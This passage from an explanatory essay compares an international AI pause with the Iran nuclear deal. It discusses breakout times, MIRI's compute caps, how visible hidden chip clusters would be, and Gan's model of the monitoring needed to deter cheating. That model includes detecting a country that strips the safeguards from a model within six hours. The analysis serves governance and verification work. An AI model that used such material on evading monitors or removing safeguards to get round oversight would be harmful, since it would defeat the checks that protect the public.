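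Meeting this target would require governments to undo some existing progress. In September, the author thought fully automated AI research was only one to two years away, and suggested destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. That could set everyone back only to the level of the best public models, which the author estimated were six to eight months behind. Adding those months gives a breakout time of roughly 18 to 32 months, so limits on chips might have to provide the remaining time.

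The threshold would be adjustable. An agreement could permit a stronger model if it allowed fewer chips, much as the JCPOA could have allowed more centrifuges with a smaller uranium stockpile. If someone leaked a training method that was 20% more efficient, the authority running the pause might order the destruction of the strongest permitted model and make the previous one the new limit. If someone published a model above the permitted level, the authority could no longer withdraw it, but it could lower the limit on how many chips anyone may hold.

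The author also lists several ways in which AI differs from uranium. Two of them make a pause easier to enforce:

- The chip supply chain has true monopolies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, about 60 a year at $200–400 million each, and only Zeiss makes their optics. Centrifuge parts generally have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier.
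- The companies with the strongest models keep the weights to themselves, so governments would know where to find them.

Other differences make it harder for an AI agreement to lengthen the time available. The world already has a large stock of poorly monitored chips, whereas Iran had no bombs when it signed. Each AI model also helps researchers build the next one faster, while a kilogram of enriched uranium does not speed up the enrichment of another.

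Iran's stock of enriched uranium did shorten its breakout time, but negotiators could use a formula to calculate by how much, and the centrifuges kept working at the same speed. A more capable AI model starts closer to the forbidden level and also speeds up the remaining research by an amount that nobody can calculate beforehand.

The larger weakness is that AI has no equivalent of the SWU. The essay gives no method for calculating a breakout time, and its author calls parts of it underspecified. MIRI's researchers would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but write that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training.

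### What limits on chips would buy

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, therefore limits the amount of computing instead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the limit would be 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. MIRI expected models trained below these limits to be safe with the training methods of 2025, and left some margin for better methods.

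By their estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, or about 11,700 chip-days. Dividing that by the number of chips in a secret cluster gives the number of days the cluster would need to reach the banned level. Koopmanschap and Barten assess how easily inspectors could find a cluster of each size if its owner made no special effort to hide it.

| Size of secret cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | What would give it away |
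|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container, with ordinary air-conditioning units outside |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Large cooling plant that satellites can usually spot |

The largest cluster would cross the threshold before inspectors could act. If MIRI's estimate is right, though, crossing it would not yet be dangerous. A run a hundred times larger than the threshold would take the 10,000 chips about four months, long enough for governments to respond if they had found the site.

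Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner might be able to hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that a thorough search of ownership records would leave about a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips unaccounted for. A breakout time calculated from declared chips would leave out hidden ones, just as Iran's left out secret centrifuges.

Better training methods would also shorten the time. Finke notes that a cap on computing does not by itself pause AI, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the two-year job on 16 chips would take eight months after one year of progress, and less than three months after two. The draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, a restriction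 that may be harder to verify than a count of chips.

The paper also considers going further and destroying the chips. It estimates that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure, far longer than anything the JCPOA achieved. It decides against this because chips have many safe uses and inspectors could monitor them. Instead, the draft would allow limits on annual chip production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

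Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so the signatories could leave the agreement before that country was ready. The remaining members would also have four months' warning that a rival was about to resume development, but this is only a third of the year that the Iran deal was meant to provide.

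### A clock that runs during the pause

Gan has modeled how the time available might change while everyone complies. In his model, two countries pause AI development, and the follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances partly through its own research and partly by learning what the leader already knows. This learning supplies 81% of its progress at first, but there is less left to learn as the follower catches up, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

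The gap stays the same during the pause, while both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a country must quadruple its computing power to double its research speed. A follower that cheats later therefore has the same gap to close but more research capacity. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a one-year pause and 5.74 months after a two-year pause.

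To find out whether the agreement would hold, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without a timely response, and 1.0 if both race. Suppose monitoring would reveal a violation at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other country has w months in which a response would still help. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − exp(−mw), as with inspections at random times. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race, so cheating does not pay if:

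3.2 × exp(−mw) + 1.0 × [1 − exp(−mw)] ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to exp(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or:

m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring also costs money, which Gan sets at 27 times m for each country, in the same units as the payoffs. Since complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. The two limits meet when w is 0.383 divided by 1.5/27, or about 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If less time is left for a response, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries.

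| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The catch-up time reaches the critical window at month 18.9, and after that the countries would no longer choose to keep the agreement. In the model, they can respond as soon as they detect a violation. If a response takes two months to carry out, the date comes earlier, at month 10.9.

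The date also depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving the cost would keep cooperation going until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from starting. The time available is shorter from the beginning when rivals are closely matched. A follower with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

Some of the remedies resemble the JCPOA's limits. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. These gains are modest compared with the Iran deal's goal of lengthening breakout time from two or three months to twelve. Limiting chip production could do more over a long pause. In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls only because computing power grows, so freezing the total stock of chips would stop the decline.

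These dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that no evidence guides the values he put on survival and strategic control. He also chose the risks of catastrophe behind the payoffs. When he substitutes the scenario's much higher risks, countries can sustain cooperation only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes it, although in the same simulation the leader goes on to reach the most advanced stage of AI first.

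The basic mechanism depends much less on these choices. If countries keep accumulating chips while their models do not improve, each will be able to break out faster as the pause goes on. A one-year response time set at the start of an agreement could be too slow a year later.

### A six-hour window in Gan's rule

Gan's rule can also show what a removal time measured in hours would demand. Six hours is about 0.0082 months, and 0.383 divided by that is about 47 findings a month. The countries in his example would pay for 0.056, about 840 times fewer. Put as waiting times, the inspectors would have to uncover a violation within about 16 hours on average, while the countries would only pay for monitoring that takes 18 months. (Sixteen hours is enough because the rule requires only a 32% chance of a finding within the first six.)

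This is only an illustration, because Gan chose the payoffs to represent a race between two countries for strategic control. Stripping the safeguards from one model would usually gain a country much less. In that race, the violator also loses its advantage when the other country resumes development, but a government cannot cancel out a rival's altered model by altering one of its own.

A weaker temptation to cheat would not help much by itself. With a six-hour window and Gan's monitoring cost, the agreement would hold only if undetected cheating were worth no more than 2.5007, against 2.5 for complying. The cost of monitoring could fall much further. Gan's figure is for uncovering a secret national programme, and an automatic comparison of files on a known machine might well cost less than a thousandth as much. The countries could then afford 47 findings a month, but they would also have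 to respond almost instantly, since any delay would use up part of the six hours.
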